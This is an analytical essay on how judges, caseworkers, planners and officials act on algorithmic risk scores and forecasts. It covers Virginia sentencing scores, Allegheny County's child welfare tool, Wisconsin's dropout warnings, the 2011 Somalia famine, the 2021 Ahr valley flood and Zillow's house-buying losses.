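*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines a risk score that Virginia added to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of jail. Judges took the score into account. An earlier version of the study (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that offenders who just qualified as low-risk were six percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than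 half of the offenders recommended for diversion based on their scores, and neither imprisonment nor reoffending fell detectably.

Much of the judges' departure from the score's recommendations concerned age. Young people reoffend more, so the score rated them as riskier, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. If judges had followed every recommendation, the chance of incarceration for young defendants would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but it rose by four. The judges trusted the score too little if the only goal was to predict crime, but many of them had understood it and decided that a 19-year-old deserved another chance. Stevenson and Doleac's simulations suggest that following every recommendation would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for the young, and we can't judge whether that trade-off is good from the score's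 accuracy.

Judges may also follow a score because doing so lowers their own risk, which is the reason the Canadian judges and lawyers gave. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a recommendation as a default with a penalty for departing from it. Some evidence for this comes from Kentucky, where bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. The economist Alex Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. This is consistent with judges feeling less exposed to blame when an algorithm has recommended release.

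There is limited evidence of the same pattern in Virginia. The state used its risk score for sex offenders only to permit longer sentences, yet their sentences became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from blame for leniency. A judge's career can end if someone they release reoffends, but few people notice when a judge jails someone who would have been harmless.

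Such protection from blame might persuade a hesitant official to act early on a model's warning, but it would apply equally to an official who stood down because of a model's forecast, even when the forecast was wrong.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on courts, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which the scores reduced the odds of incarceration by 37% and of reoffending by 15%. They call these reductions small, although a 37% cut in the odds would lower an incarceration rate of 40% to about 30%. More than half the studies had a serious risk of bias, which is a better reason for caution than the size of the reductions. Virginia's judges also seem to have used their score less over the years, whereas a growing automation bias would have led them to use it more.

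Simulations had predicted larger benefits. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one in which replacing New York's bail judges with an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 25%. Such simulations leave out judges who might overrule the algorithm because they feel sorry for a teenager or heard about a murder that morning.

### Sales forecasts and hiring tests

Forecasts are easier to check in firms' records than in courts', because a sales forecast can be compared with actual sales whether or not anyone changed it. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. In such companies, a program typically forecasts demand for each product, and planners then adjust the figure for things the program may not account for, such as an upcoming promotion.

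The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often did harm. Planners who make a large cut are probably responding to specific news, such as the loss of a customer, while small changes may only be tinkering. Cuts were much more likely to help than increases, and planners more often moved a forecast the wrong way when they raised it, which suggests optimism.

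In the laboratory, people accepted an imperfect algorithm more readily if they could change its forecasts slightly, but the planners' small changes were the ones that often reduced accuracy. Allowing such changes may still be better for a firm than having staff ignore the program, but the firm could reasonably ask for a written reason before anyone changes a forecast.

Hiring managers look more like the bail judges. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs and let managers overrule it. According to Angelova and colleagues, managers with high override rates made worse hires. If they had been acting mainly on good private information, their hires should have been better. The comparison is between managers, so some individual overrides may still have been right.

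Planners may have done better than the hiring managers because they had specific news about a product. A manager who has interviewed a likeable applicant also feels well informed, but an interview can be a poor guide to who will stay in the job. Neither study covers modern machine learning. If a newer program already accounts for promotions and customer orders, planners have less to add.

### A fault that staff caught

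In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers at the child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child will be removed from home or that somebody will call about the child again. If the score for risk of removal is 18 or higher, workers need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

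For some time, the system wrongly read certain facts about families as zero when it calculated scores live, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. An ethics board would not let researchers introduce such errors on purpose. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with what the workers did.

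Workers did not follow the tool blindly, because they investigated families with the same displayed score at different rates depending on the correct score. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, since more than half of the investigated families whose displayed scores were too low later received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

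Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the families the tool flagged for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. The lower rate shows some correction, but they still investigated most of the wrongly flagged families. Some of those families may have needed investigating for reasons the score did not cover. De-Arteaga and colleagues treat the recalculated score as correct, but it is also only a forecast.

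The fault was unusually easy to catch because the workers had done the job before the tool existed and could open the county's database to read the family history that the live score had missed. If the database itself had been wrong, they would have had only the phone call to go on. The study also does not cover recruits who have never worked without a score.

Lee and colleagues, who ran the admissions experiment, cite a study by Sele and Chugunova with the opposite result, in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. A person who sees only the algorithm's output cannot tell when it is wrong. If an organisation wants people to check an algorithm, giving them the underlying facts probably matters more than a general instruction to be sceptical.

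The tool changed whom the county investigated but did not lead it to act early more often. Among families whose correct scores would have required investigation, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after it. The share of investigations that led to services or to an existing case rose from 37% to 44%, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Workers still investigated about 45% of calls overall, probably because the county was already investigating as many as it could.

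### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System was an attempt to use prediction to help pupils early across the whole state. From 2012, the state's education department calculated each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. The models, which the department retrained every year, used more than 40 facts about pupils and their schools, including attendance, test results, suspensions and family income. School counsellors mainly used the results to decide which new high-school pupils to look at first.

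*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared these predictions with outcomes for about 215,000 pupils. The system labelled a pupil high-risk if the score plus a margin of error, usually about three points, was below 78.5. It labelled a pupil moderate-risk if the score was within that margin of 78.5.

| Label | Share of pupils | Graduated on time |
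|---|---|---|
| High risk | 11% | Under 70% |
| Moderate risk | 6% | 83% |
| Low risk | 83% | Nearly 97% |

This record is much better than that of the Fragile Families teams, and it shows that dropping out can be foreseen years ahead. The labels sorted pupils well, but the scores were badly calibrated. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's guide for schools, *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a score of 60 meant that similar pupils had graduated on time 60% of the time. About 80% of non-White pupils with that score actually graduated, while White pupils with the same 80% chance had scores of only about 35. A counsellor who relied on the guide would have been far too pessimistic about both groups. One who started with the lowest scores would have helped the White pupils first, although the two groups were equally at risk.

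Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the warnings helped by comparing pupils just above and just below each cutoff. Pupils with scores of 75.4 and 75.6 are practically alike, but only the first gets the high-risk label. If the label leads to useful help, pupils just below the cutoff should graduate more often than those just above it.

Pupils just over the high-risk line were an estimated 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate than those just under it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6. At the line between low and moderate risk, the estimated gain was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. A true gain of five points would be large, roughly the difference in graduation rates between a school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. Despite nearly a decade of records, only 1,888 pupils were close enough to the high-risk line to compare, so the data are consistent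 with a gain of that size and with no effect.

This comparison measures only what the label added for pupils near the line, not the effect of the whole system. If counsellors looked at the scores and ignored the labels, they would treat pupils with scores of 75.4 and 75.6 alike, and the comparison would miss any good the system did. Perdomo and colleagues ran a second test for effects of that kind, and it was also inconclusive. The main result can't be explained by districts never opening the system, because the comparison included only the roughly two thirds of districts that logged in at least once a year. However, a login doesn't show that anybody helped a pupil.

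Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and resources to turn a warning into effective help. The department recommended looking at high-risk pupils first and ran training sessions. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department never prescribed what schools should do about a score and collected no systematic data on what they did. García Mathewson (2023), in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, adds that The Markup's investigation found that staff were poorly trained to interpret the labels and that some pupils felt stigmatised by them. If the labels discouraged some pupils but led schools to tutor others, the two effects could have partly cancelled out.

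The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. In its letter to school districts, the department wrote that it wanted to explore tools that met the current needs of staff and students, and did not mention the research.

### Who is at risk and what would help

Perdomo and colleagues' second explanation is that finding the pupils at risk was never the hard part. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts. The researchers also trained one model on everything known about each pupil and another only on facts about schools and districts. Of the 11% of pupils the first model rated most at risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of the 11% rated most at risk by the second.

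Suppose tutoring raises a pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, unless the pupil was already almost certain to graduate. Tutoring 1,000 pupils chosen by either model would then produce 50 extra graduates, so the more accurate model would not increase the number of graduates. The school-level model overlooks struggling pupils in good schools, but it also makes it possible to offer help that a school can't give to one pupil at a time, such as smaller classes.

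The five-point figure is an assumption, and help may well work better for some pupils than for others. For example, after-school tutoring might raise the chance of graduating from 40% to 42% for 100 pupils, most of whom miss school to care for a sick parent, and from 70% to 80% for another 100 who are mainly failing maths. Two more pupils would graduate in the first group and ten more in the second. A school that used a perfect forecast to tutor the pupils most likely to drop out would choose the first group, where tutoring helps a fifth as many pupils graduate.

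To choose well which pupils to tutor, the school would have to forecast how much difference tutoring would make to each one, and it can't learn that from dropout records alone. It could learn it by tutoring a randomly chosen group of pupils and comparing their results with those of the other pupils. Even when a forecast is accurate, the claim that acting early would reduce the harm needs separate evidence.

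Trials elsewhere suggest the same. Perdomo and colleagues cite one in which about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states adopted an early warning system. After a year, slightly fewer pupils in those schools were chronically absent, but suspensions and low grades were no less common. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Schools in the first trial had serious trouble putting the system into practice, so these results reflect how busy schools use warnings and don't show how much warnings could help at best.

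### From caseworkers to leaders

Judged by accuracy, under-trust is more common than over-trust in these records. Most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city would have done better to override less, and so would the hiring managers. The clearest signs of over-trust are Allegheny County's investigations of families because of wrong flags, and perhaps Kentucky's borderline bail cases. These systems produced fairly crude scores, and staff could see that they were crude. The balance could shift with systems that write fluent explanations and are usually right.

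Leaders differ from these front-line staff in ways that could make them either worse or better at overriding. The judges in Angelova and colleagues' data decided about 600 cases each, and most still didn't learn to override well. A mayor who faces a serious flood warning a few times in a career has even less chance to learn. But the mayor can consult advisers and call the dam's operators, while the judges usually decided from a short report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

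Leaders make different decisions from their staff, such as which system to buy, where to set the cut-off, how difficult it should be to override, and how much to spend acting on each warning. Allegheny's managers decided that a worker would need a supervisor's signature to dismiss a high score, and the county's budget determined how many families workers could visit. Sceptical caseworkers can therefore ignore half the warnings while executives in the same organisation trust the system too much and assume that buying it has solved the problem.

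Wisconsin published risk scores for more than a decade on the theory that they would lead to help, but it did not systematically record what help followed. Officials could see that the predictions were accurate. To judge whether the system was worth keeping, they also needed to know what counsellors did after seeing the scores.

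## Case reports of ignored warnings and over-trusted models

Inquiries and company filings can show who received a particular forecast and what they decided next, which Wisconsin's records could not. In the cases below, good famine forecasts for Somalia produced little early action, flood warnings in Germany were too vague and reached people too slowly, and an American company lost hundreds of millions of dollars on houses that its models had helped to price. The famine and flood forecasts did not come from modern AI systems, but they show what stops leaders from acting on a forecast once they have one.

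### Somalia, 2010 and 2011

The US Agency for International Development funds a forecasting service, the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET). In August 2010, FEWS NET predicted that La Niña, a periodic cooling of the Pacific that affects weather elsewhere, would bring poor rains to East Africa. The Center for Global Development's *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (2011) quotes a later warning that herding families in southern and central Somalia, where little aid was expected, would probably become "extremely food insecure".

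By early November 2010, forecasters correctly expected the October to December rains to be poor. ENN, a network of nutrition specialists, recounts that a regional working group on food security set up a La Niña task force, which in December called for "preemptive action" to protect livelihoods and avoid a costlier emergency operation later. In March 2011, FEWS NET and its Somali partner warned specifically of famine. The April to June rains failed, and in July the United Nations declared famine in parts of southern Somalia.

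These warnings reached donor governments, which had the money, and aid agencies, which had the staff. The United States, one of the donors, had paid for the forecasts. Yet *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Bailey, 2012), a study for the think tank Chatham House, found that the humanitarian system remained inactive as the warnings accumulated. ENN's *The 2011 famine in Somalia* puts the death toll at 258,000.

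Donors may have discounted the forecasts. According to ENN, one explanation researchers have discussed is difficulty with the uncertainty of probabilistic analysis, and famine is certain only once people are starving. Other obstacles were unrelated to whether donors believed the forecasts. The Islamist group al-Shabaab controlled much of the south, and US anti-terrorism law kept aid from reaching it. Chatham House adds that politicians in donor capitals put foreign policy and domestic concerns ahead of humanitarian need. Given those priorities, an official who believed the March warning could still have had good career reasons to do nothing.

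A more accurate forecast would not have removed those reasons. In an interview on PreventionWeb, a disaster-risk website, Bailey said that two decades of work on better warning information and coordination had brought marginal improvements at best, and "did nothing at all" for Somalia. FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) also blames the lack of incentives for early action. FEWS NET has an interest in finding that its own forecasts were not the problem, but ENN agrees that they were sufficient, timely and robust.

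It is much less certain how many people earlier action would have saved. Chatham House argued that donors could have averted the famine by heeding the warnings. But conflict and rising world food prices contributed to the famine along with drought, and agencies had trouble reaching the worst areas. Money released in December might have kept many herds alive, or it might have gone unspent in Nairobi because nobody could deliver the food. A pre-agreed trigger, like the one the World Food Programme used in Bangladesh, would have dealt with the donors' hesitation but not with the obstacles created by al-Shabaab and American law.

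### The Ahr valley, July 2021

In July 2021, floods killed more than 180 people in Germany, according to the federal interior ministry (BMI). Of those, 135 died along the Ahr, a small river in the western state of Rhineland-Palatinate. Soon afterwards, Hannah Cloke, a hydrologist at the University of Reading, drew attention to a warning that the European Flood Awareness System (EFAS) had issued four days before the disaster. Many people concluded that European forecasters had predicted the flood and German officials had ignored them.

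The notices support a more complicated account. The state's environment ministry published them in Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz's *European Flood Awareness System* (2022), a reply to a question in the state parliament. Each river notice gave the chances of the river exceeding two levels, one reached on average once in five years and the other once in 20 years.

| Received by the state | River | Five-year flood | 20-year flood |
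|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July, 11:35 | Rhine in Germany | 50% | 22% |
| 11 July, 11:12 | Rhine in Germany | 49% | 25% |
| 12 July, 11:31 | Rhine in Switzerland | 84% | 37% |
| 13 July, 07:48 | Rhine in the Netherlands | 78% | 45% |
| 13 July, 11:24 | Nahe | 75% | 57% |
| 14 July, 07:43 | Moselle | 100% | 85% |
| 14 July, 11:31 | Sauer in Luxembourg | 50% | 35% |

None of the warnings named the Ahr. The warning that became famous was for the Rhine, and its senders had marked it as informal because the model's results were inconsistent. The closest to a warning for the Ahr was a flash-flood notice that EFAS sent on 13 July for the whole Trier and Koblenz region. EFAS was designed for large rivers. It used only five of the state's gauges, all on rivers draining more than 1,000 square kilometres, while the area above the main Ahr gauge at Altenahr is about 750 square kilometres.

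The notices went to the state environment agency, which responded by running its own models more often and checking who was on call. That was sensible, because the agency's system used hourly readings from about 75 gauges. The ministry was defending its own agency, but anyone can check whether the notices mention the Ahr.

The agency's models showed danger but underestimated it. The middle forecasts put the rain over the Ahr at 50 to 90 millimetres in 15 hours, and about 100 fell. According to the agency's review, local emergency services had prepared for a once-in-a-century flood of four to five metres at Altenahr. The river rose to about ten metres. Local people had forgotten similarly notorious floods in 1804 and 1910, and the agency's flood statistics left them out because they came before regular measurement. During the night, 20 of the 36 gauges in the wider region stopped sending data.

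Prosecutors spent more than two years reconstructing what the district of Ahrweiler then did. The state's justice minister gave their findings to parliament in Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz's *Sitzung des Rechtsausschusses des Landtags Rheinland-Pfalz am 23.04.2024* (2024). Weather warnings had been arriving since 12 July, and municipalities began taking precautions on the 13th. On the 14th events ran as follows:

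- At 14:34 the district's volunteer disaster inspector sent a first alert by app, warning of local flooding and telling people to avoid cellars.
- At 15:24 the district paged its emergency command team. It had no duty roster, so chance decided who turned up.
- At 17:40 the team took charge, expecting an ordinary storm with flooded cellars.
- At 19:35 a second alert told people to avoid ground-floor flats.
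- Around 21:00 the team recognised the danger to the towns on the lower Ahr.
- At 23:09 the district recommended that people leave buildings within 50 metres of the river, which was too narrow a strip.

The elected head of the district had the authority to act, and telling people to leave required no outside funding. But he had never set up an administrative crisis staff, and he spent only about an hour with the command team that evening. Officials had to reach him and others by phone or email before warning the public. The team never had an accurate picture of the whole valley, partly because most emergency calls went to a control centre in Koblenz and nobody passed on what the callers were describing.

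Prosecutors concluded that the forecasts available that morning did not require the district to evacuate the entire valley, since none predicted a flood of this kind. By 21:00 an explicit call to evacuate was urgently needed. But their expert thought that by the time the scale of the disaster was recognisable, a mass evacuation could no longer succeed, and attempting one might have killed more people. On this account, the official who waited for confirmation lost the chance to act, which is what advocates of early action fear.

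Evacuating only part of the valley was also an option. Twelve residents of a home run by the disability charity Lebenshilfe died when it flooded. According to the minutes of a Bundestag committee, a witness from the charity said the late warning was the only reason nobody got them out. The home stood in the zone that a once-in-a-century flood would cover, so moving its residents did not require a forecast of the record flood that came. It has 36 places, and moving that many people upstairs or uphill for a night is a small burden compared with the deaths it could prevent. Under the cost-loss rule, even a modest chance of a once-in-a-century flood would have justified the move.

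Prosecutors closed the case without charges in April 2024. German law required them to show with near certainty that a different decision would have saved particular people. Showing that it would have lowered the risk of death was not enough. Many residents had refused to leave when firefighters told them to, or had gone back for belongings. The chief prosecutor's office, the Generalstaatsanwaltschaft Koblenz, later upheld the closure and stressed in its *FAQ* that it was applying criminal law, not judging the quality of the emergency response. Prosecutors did find the command system deficient and some warnings late and unclear.

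Better forecasting could have helped more here than in Somalia. If a model had predicted by noon that the river would reach eight or ten metres at Altenahr, the district would have had information that neither EFAS nor the state could provide. But the state agency's review also notes that local emergency plans were not yet based on probabilities. A district told that there was a 30% chance of ten metres would have had no rule for how to respond. The review adds that most residents had received warnings but could not imagine what was coming.

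### Do voters punish prevention?

Ahrweiler's leaders had years to write a duty roster and set up a crisis staff, but no obvious incentive to do so. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) looked for the same lack of incentive in American elections. They combined data on federal spending, disaster damage and presidential election results for about 3,100 counties from 1988 to 2004. They then used a statistical model to compare each county with itself across elections, after removing nationwide changes in each election year.

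Voters rewarded disaster relief but not preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency training. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. The same increase in preparedness spending was associated with a loss of about 0.2 points, and the margin of error allows for a gain of only about 0.1. Government spending followed the same pattern, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

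Healy and Malhotra also estimated the value of preparedness spending. When a county's spending over two four-year election cycles was 1% higher, damage in the next cycle was about 0.105% lower. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so a 1% increase nationwide would have cost $6.7 million and prevented about $49.4 million in damage, or $7.37 for each dollar spent, within a single cycle. Because a levee keeps working after the next election, they also counted later benefits, reduced by 4% a year for interest and 6% for wear, which raised the estimate to about $15 per dollar.

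The $15 figure, which people who argue for prevention often cite, is much less precise than it looks. The standard error on the 0.105% estimate implies a range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the first cycle, before any assumption about later cycles. The figure is also an average over projects that the government chose to fund, and Healy and Malhotra point out that the next project would probably return less. Even the low end of the range is above a dollar, which still supports their argument that the country spent too little, but $15 is not a reliable basis for deciding whether to build a particular flood wall.

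The voting result may also overstate how many votes relief won, because counties that already supported the president's party received more generous relief. Healy and Malhotra adjusted for each county's previous vote, but this may not remove all of the bias.

They tested several reasons why preparedness might win no votes. Projects that started and finished within one presidential term won no more votes, so delay alone does not explain the result. Relief won votes only when the government paid it directly to individuals, not when it funded work such as clearing debris. They could not test whether voters never heard about preparedness, because they had no data on news coverage.

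Later research makes that last explanation more plausible. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults and found that 69% would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% preferred the reverse. They also described hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. In another experiment, about a fictional town facing a flood, participants again did not favour relief (*Prevention or relief?*, 2026).

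Respondents in surveys like these learn what the governor did, which real voters often don't know, and can easily give the responsible answer. Gilens and colleagues therefore looked at actual ballots. They found that between 1990 and 2022 voters approved nine of the 11 disaster-prevention measures that legislatures put to them, or 82%, compared with 75% of all measures referred by legislatures. The sample is small, and some of the votes were held just after a disaster, but voters were deciding whether to spend real money.

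Morvan and Paty (2023), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, studied French towns whose mayors sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. A natural disaster lowered a mayor's chances of winning, and having adopted a prevention plan did not offset this.

The two sets of findings are consistent if voters like prevention but seldom notice it. Politicians may then misjudge what voters want. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor's *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. The 2035 Initiative's summary of the same research, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, says legislators typically expect the public to care more about relief.

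A public forecast could give leaders more reason to act early, because voters can see the risk before the disaster. If a newspaper reports a 60% chance of a flood on Thursday, voters know the mayor was warned, and a mayor who moves the pumps on Tuesday can cite the forecast to justify the decision. But a mayor worried about blame may act on every published forecast, even when the risk doesn't justify the cost.

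This research helps explain Ahrweiler's missing roster and why a government might neglect levees. It explains little about the evening of 14 July, when no official was weighing the electoral effects of spending on flood protection. It also fits Somalia poorly, because the starving herders do not vote in US or British elections. The preparedness spending that Healy and Malhotra counted included things like flood control and emergency training, so voters might respond differently to money that leaders release because of a particular forecast.

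### Zillow's houses

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018 to renovate and resell within a few months. It relied on models to forecast what each house would sell for. On 2 November 2021 it told shareholders that it was closing the business, Zillow Offers, and would cut about a quarter of its staff. It reduced the book value of its houses by $304 million for the third quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. The division lost $881 million in 2021. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said that house prices were far harder to forecast than the company had expected.

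Zillow's losses also came partly from how much its leaders chose to stake on the model. The company bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter of 2021, up from 3,805 in the second, and sold only 3,032. In October it stopped signing new purchases because it could not renovate and resell houses fast enough. The backlog made forecasting harder because Zillow had to predict prices further ahead for houses awaiting renovation.

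Buying more houses protects a company only from errors that differ from house to house. Suppose each house costs $300,000 and the model is typically off by 5%, or $15,000. If half the forecasts are too high and half too low, the errors largely cancel out over 10,000 houses. But if the whole market cools and every forecast is 5% too high, the company loses $150 million. A manager who had seen only the model's average error on past sales would not know whether the errors would cancel out or add up.

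Sellers make the model's errors more expensive because they choose which offers to accept. Suppose 100 houses are each worth $300,000, and a model values half at $285,000 and half at $315,000. The model is right on average, but owners who know what their houses are worth will accept only the high offers, so the company buys 50 houses and overpays by $15,000 for each. Testing the model on all 100 houses would miss this, so the company needed to know how accurate the model was for houses whose owners had accepted.

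Shareholders who sued Zillow for damages alleged that managers had added to the model's prices in order to buy more houses and catch up with a competitor. If this is true, part of the loss came from leaders overriding the model in the direction they wanted, much like the sales planners who raised forecasts out of optimism. The filings alone aren't enough to determine how much of the loss came from the model, the overrides or the backlog.

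It is unclear whether Zillow's leaders trusted their model too much. They staked a great deal on short-range price forecasts during an extraordinary boom, when they had reason to know that the past was a poor guide. Their main rival, Opendoor, kept buying houses and lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, after interest rates rose, which suggests that the business was risky whoever ran the model. Zillow, by contrast, found its mistake and stopped within months. It could do so because houses sell quickly and every sale tests a forecast. A government that trusted a bad model of once-in-a-century floods might not discover the error for decades.

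### What inquiries leave out

People rarely investigate an ignored warning unless disaster follows, so ignored warnings look far more reliable than they are. Suppose donors ignore 60 warnings, each giving a 30% chance of famine. If the forecasts are calibrated, famine will follow about 18 of them. Someone who reads inquiries into only those 18 will find that every warning came true, and may conclude that donors should have known.

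Donors might have been wrong to ignore all 60 warnings, since a 30% chance of famine justifies a great deal of spending. But that conclusion depends on the probability of famine and the cost of acting, and the 18 inquiries provide no further evidence for it.

Case reports of over-trusted models also overrepresent failures, because a company that relies on a price model and makes money has no write-down to explain. Successful early action gets less attention too. During the 2017–2018 drought in the Horn of Africa, donors expanded aid without waiting for a famine declaration, and aid agencies believe this saved many lives. That drought is much less well known than the one in 2011.

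Hindsight distorts the cases that do get investigated. The 22% in the notice of 10 July meant that the Rhine would probably stay below its 20-year level, and it concerned a different river from the one where 135 people died, but after the flood it looked like a clear signal. The prosecutors' expert refused to simulate what a better command system would have achieved in Ahrweiler, partly to avoid judging events by their outcome. According to the state ministry, Cloke herself told a meeting of EFAS users that October that she now understood the disaster had happened because nobody could imagine a flood of that size.

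A fair sample would start from forecasts instead of disasters. Researchers could take every EFAS notice over ten years that gave at least a 20% chance of a 20-year flood, whether or not a flood followed. For each notice, they would need to record when it reached an official who could act, what other information, money and powers that official had, what the official did, and what it cost. Assessors should judge each decision from a file that omits the outcome. The sample would also need floods for which no model gave a warning, to find cases where officials stood down because the forecast was reassuring. It would also need similar districts that received no forecasts, to see whether officials with forecasts acted sooner.

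For companies, the equivalent is a list of every firm that began using a model for a given kind of decision, compiled before anyone knows which firms will fail.

Part of the flood record already exists. After a notice from EFAS, the state agency in Rhineland-Palatinate reports back on whether a flood occurred, and its review of July 2021 marked both false alarms and events that were worse than predicted. The same form could also record whether a mayor decided to close a road or leave it open.
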